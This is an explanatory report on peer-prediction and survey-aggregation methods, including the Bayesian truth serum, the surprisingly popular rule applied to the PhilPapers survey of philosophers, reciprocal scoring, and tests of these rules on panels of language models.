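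Lehmann sees a contradiction in asking how many guilty colleagues would confess. The question assumes that some respondents will lie, but the truth serum is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the other respondents are honest. The researchers still told respondents that honesty would be rewarded.

Fiedler and Schwarz disputed the survey's high estimates. They surveyed German psychologists using reworded questions and a different definition of prevalence, and found a prevalence below 10% for failing to report all measures. Agnoli and colleagues later repeated the original survey in Italy, where 47.9% admitted the same practice. The wording may therefore explain much of the disagreement, though the countries and definitions also differed.

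The original team had tested the effect of the answer format on 133 people at a conference, asking about 25 practices. People who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Presumably, some people who had done something once or twice preferred to answer no. Whether the question said "falsifying data" or "I have falsified data" made no difference.

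The dispute over wording mainly affects the estimates of how common the practices are. Both groups in the original survey read the same questions, so the wording doesn't explain why the truth-serum group admitted to more. But changing the answer options raised admissions by about 60%, compared with about 11% for the truth serum.

### Donations, health and philosophy

Surveys often ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a national park. People tend to be more generous when the money is imaginary. Weaver and Prelec measured this by asking people to vote on a $4 donation to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US public agency that funds art projects. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. In a group that voted hypothetically but had truth-serum payments, support was 47%.

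Only 114 people were divided among the four groups, so the 47% is uncertain by almost 20 points in either direction. In a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee, which Lehmann reviews, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. Announcing the truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Warning people that hypothetical votes tend to be too generous worked equally well.

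Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice-matching, which pays respondents partly for the answers of others who made the same choice. They asked people in Warsaw what they would pay for new solar panels, then had them divide a sum of money between reforestation and other uses. For the method to work, respondents had to believe that people who would pay more for solar panels would also give more to reforestation. According to Lehmann, only 54% believed this, and 25% believed the opposite. Choice-matching raised the amounts people said they would pay, but the study had no real payments to compare them with. People usually exaggerate their generosity when the payment is hypothetical, so the higher amounts may have been less honest.

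The truth serum may have nothing to correct when people have little reason to lie. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic asked respondents about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages, and the truth serum did not change their answers. When the researchers preselected one of the options on the screen, people in both groups chose it more often, but the effect was slightly smaller in the truth-serum group. Respondents in that group may simply have paid more attention because they thought their answers would be scored.

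The results for philosophy are inconsistent. Schoenegger asked online participants seven philosophical questions and found that announcing the truth serum significantly changed the answers to four of them. A follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen, with different questions on partly similar topics, found no effect. Even the changes in the first study don't show that people became more honest. Psychologists who have falsified data have a clear motive to hide it, but it is much less clear which answer to a philosophical puzzle people would be embarrassed to give.

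### Methods that people can understand

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is "limited and generally weak", and he doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He thinks telling respondents that honesty pays has a small but reliable effect. But the effect could weaken if respondents learned that the claim wasn't always true, and he wants researchers to consider whether making it is ethical.

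He gives an example in which it seems to have been false. In a survey of experts on future energy prices, forecasts of a rise of 11% to 25% or of more than 50% would have earned high truth-serum scores, while forecasts between those ranges would have earned negative ones. He takes this pattern as a sign that the formula's assumptions did not hold.

The alternative is to explain the payments properly. This is difficult with the truth serum, which is one reason he favours simpler methods. In one experiment he reviews, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained a version of the Bayesian market to participants but did not tell them that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to guess which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen, and they could do a tedious task to see one marble from that box. Those in the market did the task more often than people paid a flat fee, but less often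 than people whose pay depended on guessing correctly.

However, people who understand the payments may find ways to exploit them. Gao and colleagues let Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and showed them the possible payoffs. The workers soon learned to coordinate on dishonest reports that paid better, while workers paid a flat fee were more honest. This game made coordination unusually easy, and reporting honestly took no effort, so a flat fee had an advantage it might not have in a more demanding task. Lehmann thinks new methods should have to do better than simply asking people, since most respondents already seem to be fairly honest.

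### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that is much easier to explain. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median forecast. The question can be about something nobody will ever observe, such as how many lives a policy would have saved.

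The hope is that skilled forecasters will look for the truth because they expect the other group to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

But they could also settle on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. If the others know that at least one forecaster always does the careful modelling, only the 500 million equilibrium remains. This assumes that everyone who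 does the modelling expects it to lead to the same answer.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage a forecaster from reporting private evidence, as the panel judging the painting shows. Suppose each member now reports the probability that the painting is expensive. Those who notice the sign of a high price believe it is about 63%, and the others about 7%. Even if the painting is expensive, only 30% of the panel will notice the sign, so the median will be 7% either way. Reciprocal scoring rewards a member for matching the consensus she expects, so one who notices the sign should report 7%. The truth serum rewards her for an answer that she expects to be more common than the group predicts. In a large panel, she can therefore expect an information score of about +0.68 for voting "expensive" and −0.15 for voting "cheap".

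Karger and colleagues recognise that private evidence is a problem and suggest large teams whose members share what they find. In their example, a forecaster finds an article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But the person who finds it must also convince enough of her teammates to move the median. Convincing them seems easier with a published article than with a philosophical intuition.

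In a test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for being closest to the actual outcomes. The reciprocal group could win the same amount for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a lottery for the same prizes. The errors below are on a scale where zero is the control group's average and lower numbers are better.

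| Group | Typical error of the main forecast | Typical error when forecasters also gave a range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for predicting the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for predicting the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both paid groups were significantly more accurate than the control group. The two paid groups did not differ significantly on the main forecast. When the researchers also counted the high and low estimates that participants gave for each question, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the group paid for predicting the outcome.

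Lehmann points out that only one group in this experiment was predicting the other. Amateurs tried to match a panel of better forecasters, who were themselves trying to predict real outcomes, so an amateur could reasonably treat the panel's forecast as close to the truth. If both groups were equally skilled and nobody would ever learn the outcome, they might be more tempted to settle on an easy answer.

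A second study did use two groups, each with about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of several policies. Without the word "immediately", a forecaster might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to introduce a mandate when many people are dying. The two groups gave similar answers, and Karger and colleagues consider the resulting recommendations sensible even in hindsight. But nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't choose, so the agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

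In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how useful a question is or how insightful an explanation is. The organiser can choose forecasters for these tasks by their records on short-term questions, though people who predict next month's oil price well may not be as good at predicting the next century.

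## What philosophers believe against what they predicted

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports a survey in which professional philosophers gave their views on thirty questions, such as whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. Some of them also predicted how their colleagues would answer. The questions have no answer key, but the results include both votes and predictions, so anyone can apply the surprisingly popular rule to them.

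Bourget and Chalmers instead wanted to know what philosophers think, partly because philosophers' beliefs about the profession affect how they argue. They imagine a philosopher who accepts a certain distinction and thinks it would strengthen her article, but leaves it out because she believes most of her colleagues reject it. If most of them actually accept it, her mistake has made the article worse.

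### How the philosophers voted and predicted

The survey took place online in November 2009 and is known as the PhilPapers Survey, after an index of philosophy research. Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, including 62 in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. They chose the departments mainly from a ranking that favours analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Of those invited, 931 (47%) completed the survey.

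The questions were only short labels, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and both counted as votes for it. They could also choose other responses, such as that they accepted both answers, that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter.

Of the same target group, 216 people also made predictions. In *The Philosophical Metasurvey*, Bourget and Chalmers (2009) asked people who had taken the survey what percentage of the target group would choose each answer and what percentage would choose something else. They offered no reward for accurate predictions. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, they say they considered a prize for the best predictor but decided against it because it might have encouraged people to guess when they had no idea.

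The predictions were wrong by about 15 percentage points on average. For a question with two answers, that is like predicting an even split when the real one is 35 to 65. On four questions, the group's average prediction was wrong about which answer was most popular.

### The missing "other" answers

Before comparing votes with predictions, Bourget and Chalmers removed everyone who had chosen neither side. One question was whether knowledge comes mainly from the senses (empiricism) or from reason (rationalism). Empiricism got 35.0% of the answers, rationalism got 27.8%, and 37.2% were "other". Without the "other" answers, rationalism's share becomes 27.8 out of 62.8, or 44.3%. Bourget and Chalmers rescaled each person's predictions in the same way and then averaged them.

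They did this because philosophers greatly underestimated how many people would answer "other". Bourget and Chalmers suspected that this had more to do with how people answer surveys than with philosophy.

That may be true of people who skipped a question or didn't know the subject. But 11.4% of all respondents accepted a view between empiricism and rationalism, and 9.8% thought the question was too unclear to answer. Specialists were more likely than others to reject the choices offered, and 39% of them did so on this question.

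The surprisingly popular rule favors answers that many people give but few predict, so "other" might well have won on some questions if it had been kept as an answer. Because it was left out, the verdicts below apply only to philosophers who were willing to choose a side.

### Where the rule disagrees with the majority

The table shows the surprisingly popular answers to twelve of the thirty questions. The predicted and actual shares come from Bourget and Chalmers, though some were calculated by subtracting the opposing answer's share from 100%. The surprise gaps and verdicts were calculated for this report. The questions are paraphrased, since the survey used only labels.

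| Question | Surprisingly popular answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Surprise gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Yes | 32.3% | 54.3% | +22.0 |
| Are some statements true purely because of what they mean? | Yes (analytic-synthetic distinction) | 50.0% | 70.6% | +20.6 |
| Are laws of nature just regularities in what happens? | No (non-Humean view) | 52.1% | 69.8% | +17.7 |
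| Does what counts as "knowing" depend on the context in which someone says it? | Yes (contextualism) | 39.0% | 54.1% | +15.1 |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) | 52.9% | 67.0% | +14.1 |
| Does knowledge come mainly from the senses or from reason? | Reason (rationalism) | 33.5% | 44.3% | +10.8 |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | Yes (Platonism) | 43.5% | 51.0% | +7.5 |
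| Does God exist? | No (atheism) | 76.0% | 83.3% | +7.3 |
| Is the mind entirely physical? | No (non-physicalism) | 27.6% | 32.4% | +4.8 |
| Which ethical theory is right? | Deontology, which is based on duties | 34.4% | 38.3% | +3.9 |
| Would you survive if a machine destroyed your body and rebuilt it from new matter? | No | 45.5% | 46.3% | +0.8 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | 40.0% | 40.4% | +0.4 |

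In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You must decide whether to also take a second box, which certainly contains a smaller prize.

On 23 of the 30 questions, the surprisingly popular answer also got the most votes. On five others, including Newcomb's problem and the rebuilt body, the predictions were within 1.2 points of the vote, which is too close to give a clear result. The rule clearly overturns a majority only twice, in favour of rationalism and non-physicalism.

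Many of the other gaps might exist only because unsure philosophers predicted an even split. The group's average prediction for the analytic-synthetic distinction, for example, was exactly 50%. But such guesses make a minority view less likely to be surprisingly popular, so they can't explain the verdicts for rationalism and non-physicalism. They also can't explain the verdicts for Platonism and objective aesthetic value, which narrowly won the vote although the group expected them to lose.

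In ethics, the surprisingly popular answer depends on whether one measures surprise by the difference between votes and predictions or by their ratio. Deontology has the largest difference. Virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, got 26.8% of the votes against a prediction of 24.1%, a ratio of about 1.11, which is almost the same as deontology's. The only clear result is that consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, was less popular than predicted.

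### How much could be chance

A rough calculation shows which gaps are too large to be sampling error. After removing the "other" answers, about 585 people voted on rationalism, so the standard error of its share is about 2 points. If individual predictions typically vary by 20 points, which is probably a cautious assumption, the standard error of the average prediction is about 1.4 points. The gap between the two then has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way.

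Rationalism's gap of 10.8 points is well outside that margin. Non-physicalism's gap of 4.8 points is only just outside its margin of about 4 points, and with thirty questions, one or two gaps could exceed their margins by chance. Deontology's gap is inside its margin. The paper's appendix gives narrower margins for the votes, such as 1.5 points for physicalism, but the usual formula for a sample of 931 gives about 3 points.

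Differences in who responded could matter more than chance. In their first comments on the results, Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that philosophers sympathetic to their own views may have been more likely to take part, and Chalmers is a well-known critic of physicalism. Suppose 27.6% of the target group reject physicalism, as their colleagues predicted. If 54% of them completed the survey and only 43% of the physicalists did, non-physicalism would get 32.4% of the votes, which would account for the whole gap.

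A difference in response rates of this size is possible. Rates ranged from about 43% for people who had published on continental philosophy to 66% for those who had published on metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy itself. The rate for epistemology, the study of knowledge, was 58%. Adjusting for gender and region changed the main results by less than one point, but nobody could adjust for the views of people who didn't answer. The verdict on rationalism is safer, because differing response rates could produce its gap only if rationalists were almost 60% more likely than empiricists to respond.

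### Views that come in packages

The thirty verdicts are not independent pieces of evidence. Philosophers who believe in knowledge that doesn't depend on experience also tend to accept rationalism and the analytic-synthetic distinction. Moral realists tend to believe in objective aesthetic value and abstract objects. Philosophers underestimated the support for all of these views.

A single mistaken belief about the profession could therefore explain many of the gaps. Perhaps philosophers overestimated how sceptical their colleagues were about anything that science can't observe. W. V. Quine's attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction, for example, is so famous that philosophers may think it persuaded more of their colleagues than it did.

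The rule also ignores connections between questions, so its verdicts on related questions can fit together badly. The survey asked about zombies, which in philosophy are beings physically identical to conscious people but with no experiences. A well-known argument for non-physicalism is that if zombies are possible, there seems to be more to the mind than the physical. The rule favours non-physicalism but rejects the view that zombies are possible, which got 31.1% of the votes, less than the predicted 36.5%. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, since someone can reject physicalism for other reasons, but a philosopher who accepted both would have to give up one of the main arguments for non-physicalism.

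### Did philosophers learn from their own opinions?

The Bayesian truth serum assumes that people who hold a view will give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it. Bourget and Chalmers's survey seems at first to show the opposite, because philosophers underestimated the popularity of their own views by an average of 2.5 points.

However, most people hold majority views, and in this survey almost everyone underestimated the size of the majorities. If 80% of people hold a view and everyone predicts 62%, four out of five people will underestimate support for their own view, even though their opinions didn't affect their predictions. By the same reasoning, the published averages for all thirty questions suggest that philosophers whose predictions were unrelated to their views would have underestimated support for their own side by about 4 points. The actual underestimate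 was smaller, which is weak evidence that philosophers expected somewhat more support for their own views than their opponents did, as the theory requires.

Another sign of this is that the best predictors tended to hold the views that the group had underestimated most, such as the view that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience (a correlation of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People who expect others to share their opinion will predict more accurately whenever that opinion is more common than the group thinks, whether or not it is true. So the correlation doesn't necessarily support those views, even though in Prelec's theory people with better evidence about the truth also predict the vote better. Age was a slightly better guide to accuracy than any of these views. Younger philosophers predicted better, perhaps because their older colleagues had an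 outdated picture of the profession.

The published averages are not enough to apply Prelec and colleagues' method for questions with several answers, which needs the predictions of each side separately, or to calculate the information score, which needs every individual prediction. The prediction form told respondents that a limited number of other researchers might receive their answers without names, so someone with access to these data could do both calculations.

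### Comparing the verdicts with specialists' views

If the rule finds the answers favoured by people with better evidence, we might expect those answers to match the ones specialists favour. Bourget and Chalmers list the questions on which specialists and other philosophers differed most, again excluding the "other" answers.

| Surprisingly popular answer | Support among other philosophers | Support among specialists | Specialists' field |
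|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalism | 42% | 56% | Epistemology |
| Platonism | 47% | 62% | Metaphysics |
| Objective aesthetic value | 54% | 74% | Aesthetics |
| Deontology | 36% | 50% | Normative ethics |
| Atheism | 87% | 21% | Philosophy of religion |
| Non-Humean laws | 72% | 54% | Philosophy of science |
| Contextualism | 59% | 45% | Epistemology and philosophy of language |
| Externalism about justification | 65% | 49% | Epistemology |

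Externalism about justification is the view that a belief can be justified by something the believer isn't aware of. The specialists' figure for contextualism may be wrong, because the paper also gives 61% for the main rival view, and the two add up to more than 100%. But both figures suggest that specialists support contextualism less than other philosophers do.

The full list covers 13 questions. The rule gives no clear answer on two of them, Newcomb's problem and a question about moral motivation. On seven of the other 11, specialists favour the rule's answer more than non-specialists do, or favour an answer it rejects less. On the remaining four, they lean the other way. Coin tosses would match the specialists on at least seven of 11 questions about 27% of the time, so the comparison hardly supports the rule. The seven matches also aren't fully independent, because philosophers' answers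 to different questions tend to be correlated.

Even a perfect match would not prove much. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but people who already believe in God have more reason than atheists to spend their careers on the subject. Similarly, someone who doubts that aesthetic value is objective may see less point in specialising in aesthetics. A single survey can't separate specialists who held their view before they chose the field from those whom the arguments convinced. Surveying students before they choose a field and again years later would help.

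There is still a case for trusting specialists. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) finds no convergence on the big questions, even though philosophers have published more and more over the long term. But according to the London School of Economics' summary of the paper, progress may take place in small research communities rather than in the profession as a whole. If so, many big questions may in a sense already have answers that other philosophers haven't noticed.

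The surprisingly popular rule could find such answers only if the specialists' views affected the vote enough. In the survey, 47 of the 931 respondents specialised in philosophy of religion. Even if these specialists were right about God, the rule would still choose atheism, because respondents as a whole overestimated the share of theists (24.0% predicted, 16.7% actual). The rule can't choose the answer of a small group of experts if everyone else overestimates how many people agree with it.

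### Is a philosophical view more common because it is true?

The guarantee for the surprisingly popular rule holds only if an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. The truth about state capitals affects votes through maps and textbooks, but it is much harder to explain how the truth about time or numbers could affect a vote.

The A-theory of time holds that the present moment is objectively special, while the rival B-theory treats past, present and future as equally real parts of a single block. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asks how the special status of the present could have affected anyone's brain, since a person in a block universe would presumably have the same thoughts. If so, the same number of people would believe the A-theory whether or not it is true, and no method of counting them can show which theory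 is true.

One reply is that the same objection would apply to mathematics. Nobody has observed that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the fact doesn't act on anyone's brain. Mathematicians believe it because they can follow a proof, and people who reason well are more likely to accept a true mathematical claim than a false one. Philosophical truths might affect opinion in the same way. If a view is true, any argument against it must contain a mistake, and careful people have a chance of finding it.

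If philosophers are even slightly better than chance at finding the right answer, we have some reason to take their votes seriously. Smith points out in *What Philosophical Consensus Can Tell Us About Philosophical Progress* that one can use Condorcet's jury theorem to defend the assumption that if philosophers agreed, they would agree on the truth. But the theorem requires them to think independently. For the surprisingly popular rule, they would also need private evidence, and it isn't obvious what that would be when everyone can read the same arguments. It might be a philosopher's intuitions about a case, or a mistake she has noticed in an argument that others accept.

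The lack of agreement among philosophers counts against the comparison with mathematics. Philosophy Now's *The P Word* discusses a 2015 article in which Chalmers argues that if philosophers' methods reliably led to the truth, we would expect them to have converged on answers to the big questions, and they have not. Physicalists and their opponents have been arguing for centuries. Even a consensus might be wrong, and Chalmers thinks the physicalist majority probably is. The rule's result matches his view, but the gap between belief and prediction is small, and his survey may have attracted people who share his views.

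A defender of the rule can reply that it was designed for groups that disagree. It needs only enough people to find the truth to change the vote, even if most don't. A philosopher who keeps a view she believes is unpopular may also have a good reason for it, since her colleagues will expect her to defend it more thoroughly. But she may instead keep it out of stubbornness or because of her upbringing, and her vote would be the same.

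The size of the gaps makes this defence harder to believe. In the model behind the rule, the average prediction lies between the vote an answer would get if it were true and the vote it would get if it were false. Philosophers predicted that 32.3% would vote for objective aesthetic value, and 54.3% did. If the model is right and the view is true, fewer than 32.3% would have voted for it had it been false. The two votes would then differ by more than a fifth of the philosophers who chose a side. It seems much more likely that philosophers misjudged their colleagues. For rationalism, the two votes would have to differ by at least 10.8 points, which is less extreme but still large for a question philosophers have debated for centuries.

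The gap in the table would also appear if 44% of these philosophers would favour rationalism whether it was true or false, and the rest of the profession thought it old-fashioned and predicted only about 34%. In that case, the gap would not be evidence about where knowledge comes from.

### Training, fashion and questions without an answer

Philosophers' views vary with where they work and when they were born. Philosophers in the United Kingdom are more likely than others to accept disjunctivism, a theory of perception (a correlation of 0.20), and those in the United States are less likely to (−0.14). Younger philosophers and those in Australasia are more likely to accept the B-theory of time. Perception and time presumably work the same way everywhere, so something other than the truth must explain these differences. Teachers may pass their views on to students, and departments may hire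 people who think as they do. The profession surveyed was also fairly uniform, since 69% of the 715 respondents who said where they got their doctorates had studied in the United States.

If philosophers share a mistake because they had the same teachers, surveying more of them won't correct it. The surprisingly popular rule will even favour a fashionable view that has spread faster than people realise.

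These influences may be limited, however, because most of the correlations with age, gender and region were around 0.1, which explains only a small part of the differences in opinion. Philosophers with similar training still disagree about most things. Some of that disagreement could come from differences in how well they have understood the arguments, but the survey gives no way to measure how much.

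Some of the questions may not have a correct answer. When asked whether a person would survive having her body rebuilt from new matter, 6% of respondents said there was no fact of the matter, and 4% said the same about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Few people chose this option on any question, but they could be right. Someone who knew every physical detail of the rebuilding might have nothing left to discover and would only have to decide how to use the word "survive". In that case, the surprisingly popular answer would show that philosophers misunderstood how other philosophers use the word.

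Moral questions raise a similar difficulty. More than a quarter of the respondents leaned towards moral anti-realism, and on some versions of that view, there is no fact about what to do with the trolley apart from people's attitudes. One would need to settle whether moral realism is true before trusting the rule's answer about the trolley. The rule favours realism, but relying on it here would assume that its answers to philosophical questions tend to be true.

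The surprise gaps give philosophers a reason to reconsider some views. If a philosopher rejected rationalism partly because she thought hardly anyone believed it, she should give that reason less weight. This holds even if rationalism's popularity doesn't depend on its truth, because she overestimated how many colleagues she would disagree with if she accepted it.

### Why nobody can simply repeat the survey

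Between 2009 and 2020, views in comparable departments did not move consistently towards the rule's verdicts. Rationalism's share rose from 44% to 47%, again excluding "other" answers, but non-physicalism fell from 32% to 31% and objective aesthetic value from 54% to 50%. Platonism stayed close to 50%. The changes are small, and fashion could explain a move in either direction.

The 2020 survey did not collect predictions. PhilPapers (2020) explained that they would be less interesting because the results of the first survey were now well known. Philosophers who remembered those results could have predicted the new vote quite accurately whatever their own views, leaving little difference between predictions and votes for the rule to use.

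No published study appears to have used the surprisingly popular rule to judge philosophers' answers. Schoenegger's study and its follow-up, *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the truth serum changed people's answers to philosophical questions, not which answers were right.

The 2020 survey would have been a good opportunity to test the rule, because 70 of its 100 questions were new and philosophers could have predicted the answers to those without having seen an earlier result. The votes are now public, so a new test would need either questions the survey has not asked or respondents who have not seen the results.

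## Tests with language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions at little cost. An organiser could apply the surprisingly popular rule to a panel of models instead of people by asking each model to answer a question and predict how the others will answer. Several researchers have tried this on questions with known answers. Others have adapted peer prediction to train and evaluate models, rewarding answers that help predict other models' answers.

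Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a panel of them may not contain the informed minority that the rule depends on.

### Five models and five ways of counting votes

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each model every question 25 times. A language model generates its words partly at random, so its answers can vary, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The researchers used separate prompts to ask for a yes-or-no answer, a confidence rating, and the percentage of language models that would answer yes.

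The tests used 100 factual questions, 100 questions about whether a described situation makes sense, and 100 forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. Another 35 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Each model's result comes from a vote among only its own 25 answers, and the table averages these results across models.

| Questions | Single answer | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Confidence-weighted vote | Vote weighted by predicted popularity | Surprisingly popular answer |
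|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Common sense | 64% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| Forecasts | 51% | 50% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Expert exam | 20% | 19% | 16% | 16% | 19% | 19% |

No rule consistently beat a single answer. Pooling all five models' answers, which gave 125 votes per question, didn't consistently improve results either. But with 100 questions, each model's result is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of one or two points.

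The common-sense results look wrong. One model, gpt-oss-120b, answered correctly 65% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 41% of the questions. Even if all its answers were correct on those questions, about 40% of its answers on the rest must have been correct too. Votes that close should often change with repeated sampling, yet changing the temperature altered the most common answer in only 1.5% of cases on this set. An error in processing the answers therefore seems likely.

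Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard the forecasts as the clearest failure, because a good rule should have picked out whatever expertise the models had. But the models may have had none, since their single answers were no better than coin tosses.

A panel made of one model's repeated answers is also a poor test of the surprisingly popular rule. All 25 answers come from the same training and differ only by chance, so none of them reflects private evidence. The pooled panel is a fairer test, since different models might have learned different things.

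### A rule that worked better in reverse

On the 35 exam questions, the researchers also reversed the rule and chose the answer that was less popular than predicted, which was right 80% of the time. They conclude that the surprise gap can favor the wrong answer on some kinds of question.

That conclusion is hard to draw from questions on which the models were nearly always wrong. The majority vote of gpt-oss-120b was right 8.7% of the time, so the opposite answer would have been right 91% of the time. When a group does far worse than chance, reversing almost any rule that roughly follows its votes will usually give the right answer.

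The models did so badly partly because the exam's creators rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Among yes-or-no questions, this tends to leave those where something leads models towards the wrong answer. An organiser could benefit from reversing the rule only if he knew that his questions had been selected this way.

In the appendix, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report instead that the rule brought large gains on the exam and lowered accuracy on the factual questions. Neither claim fits the main text or the results for individual models, where the rule and the majority vote did about equally well on both sets. They may be referring to the pooled votes. They mention an accuracy of 5.7% on the exam, or two questions out of 35, but don't name the rule that produced it. If it was the pooled majority vote, the surprisingly popular rule raised the number of correct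 answers from two to seven, still below the 17 or so expected from tossing a coin.

All five models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Newer models would probably answer more of these questions correctly, but they may not make a better panel if they still make the same mistakes as each other.

### Mistakes that models share

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Shared errors are more revealing on mathematics problems, which have many possible wrong answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 200 answers from each model to each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong answers. On 53% of the problems that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer.

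On a harder set of competition problems, the wrong answers were more varied. The most common wrong answer made up between 20% and 63% of them.

To test whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts, the researchers gave them 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Because kappa corrects for an overall preference for one letter, these pairs must have reacted similarly to particular strings. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this, but overlapping training text still might, since models learn habits as well as facts from it.

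Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 did little to make the panel more diverse, changing a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. The researchers also cite Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, stronger models could be more accurate individually but gain less from voting.

The models' vote predictions followed the actual votes closely, but their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Accurate vote predictions alone don't help the surprisingly popular rule, because they leave no gap between the predicted and actual votes for the rule to use.

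### Four models reviewing code

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items and compared majority voting with the surprisingly popular rule and several versions of the truth-serum score. Every alternative was about one percentage point less accurate than the majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

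The differences were statistically significant, but they seem to rest on very few items. For the surprisingly popular rule, the p-value was 0.0078, which is the chance that eight tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. This suggests that the rule chose the same answer as the majority on all but about eight of the 871 items, and that the majority was right on those eight. The size of the gap fits this, since eight items are 0.9% of the total.

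According to Liu, the theory fits language models badly because their shared training breaks the assumption of independent signals, they don't respond strategically to a payment, and their stated confidence isn't a coherent probability.

The truth-serum scores did improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. They reduced the average calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes this to the scores pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle. Four models that share a mistake can easily be unanimous, so their agreement doesn't make an answer nearly certain. The scores might therefore help an organiser judge how far to trust a panel, even if he uses the majority's answer.

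### Weighting models by how often they agree

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from two other methods. One, Optimal Weight, gives each model a weight based on its accuracy. For a question with two answers, the weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model is right to the chance that it is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better model can outvote five of the weaker ones.

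The organiser usually doesn't know these accuracies, but he can estimate them without an answer key from how often the models agree. Suppose three models answer many yes-or-no questions. Models A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If all three are better than chance and make independent mistakes, their accuracies must be 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C.

Shared mistakes distort the calculation. If B and C shared enough mistakes to agree on 58% of the questions instead of 56%, the organiser would estimate about 85% accuracy for both A and B and could no longer tell that A was better.

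### The inverse rule

Ai and colleagues' other method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, changes the predictions that the organiser subtracts from the votes. Despite its name, it doesn't reverse the rule's verdict the way Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did on the exam questions.

The organiser calculates these predictions from past answers rather than asking the models for them. One input, for example, is how often GPT-4o chose option A when another model did. The ordinary surprisingly popular rule subtracts the share of votes expected given each model's answer, while the inverse rule subtracts the share expected if each model had given a different answer.

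When there are two possible answers, both rules are weighted votes. The ordinary rule gives a model less weight the more it tends to agree with the others, because its vote then raises the expected support for its own answer. The inverse rule gives such a model more weight, which favours the more accurate models if mistakes are independent, because more accurate models then agree with the others more often.

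Ai and colleagues give an example with two models that are always right and two that guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied, and the ordinary rule picks the guessers' answer while the inverse rule picks the correct one. Overall, the inverse rule is always correct, majority voting with random tie-breaking is correct 87.5% of the time, and the ordinary rule is correct 75% of the time.

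This doesn't contradict the guarantee for the ordinary rule, because the predictions here contain much less information. Ai and colleagues put the answer options in random order and calculate predictions from the labels alone, so whatever makes one answer tempting on a particular question, as with Philadelphia, can't affect the predictions.

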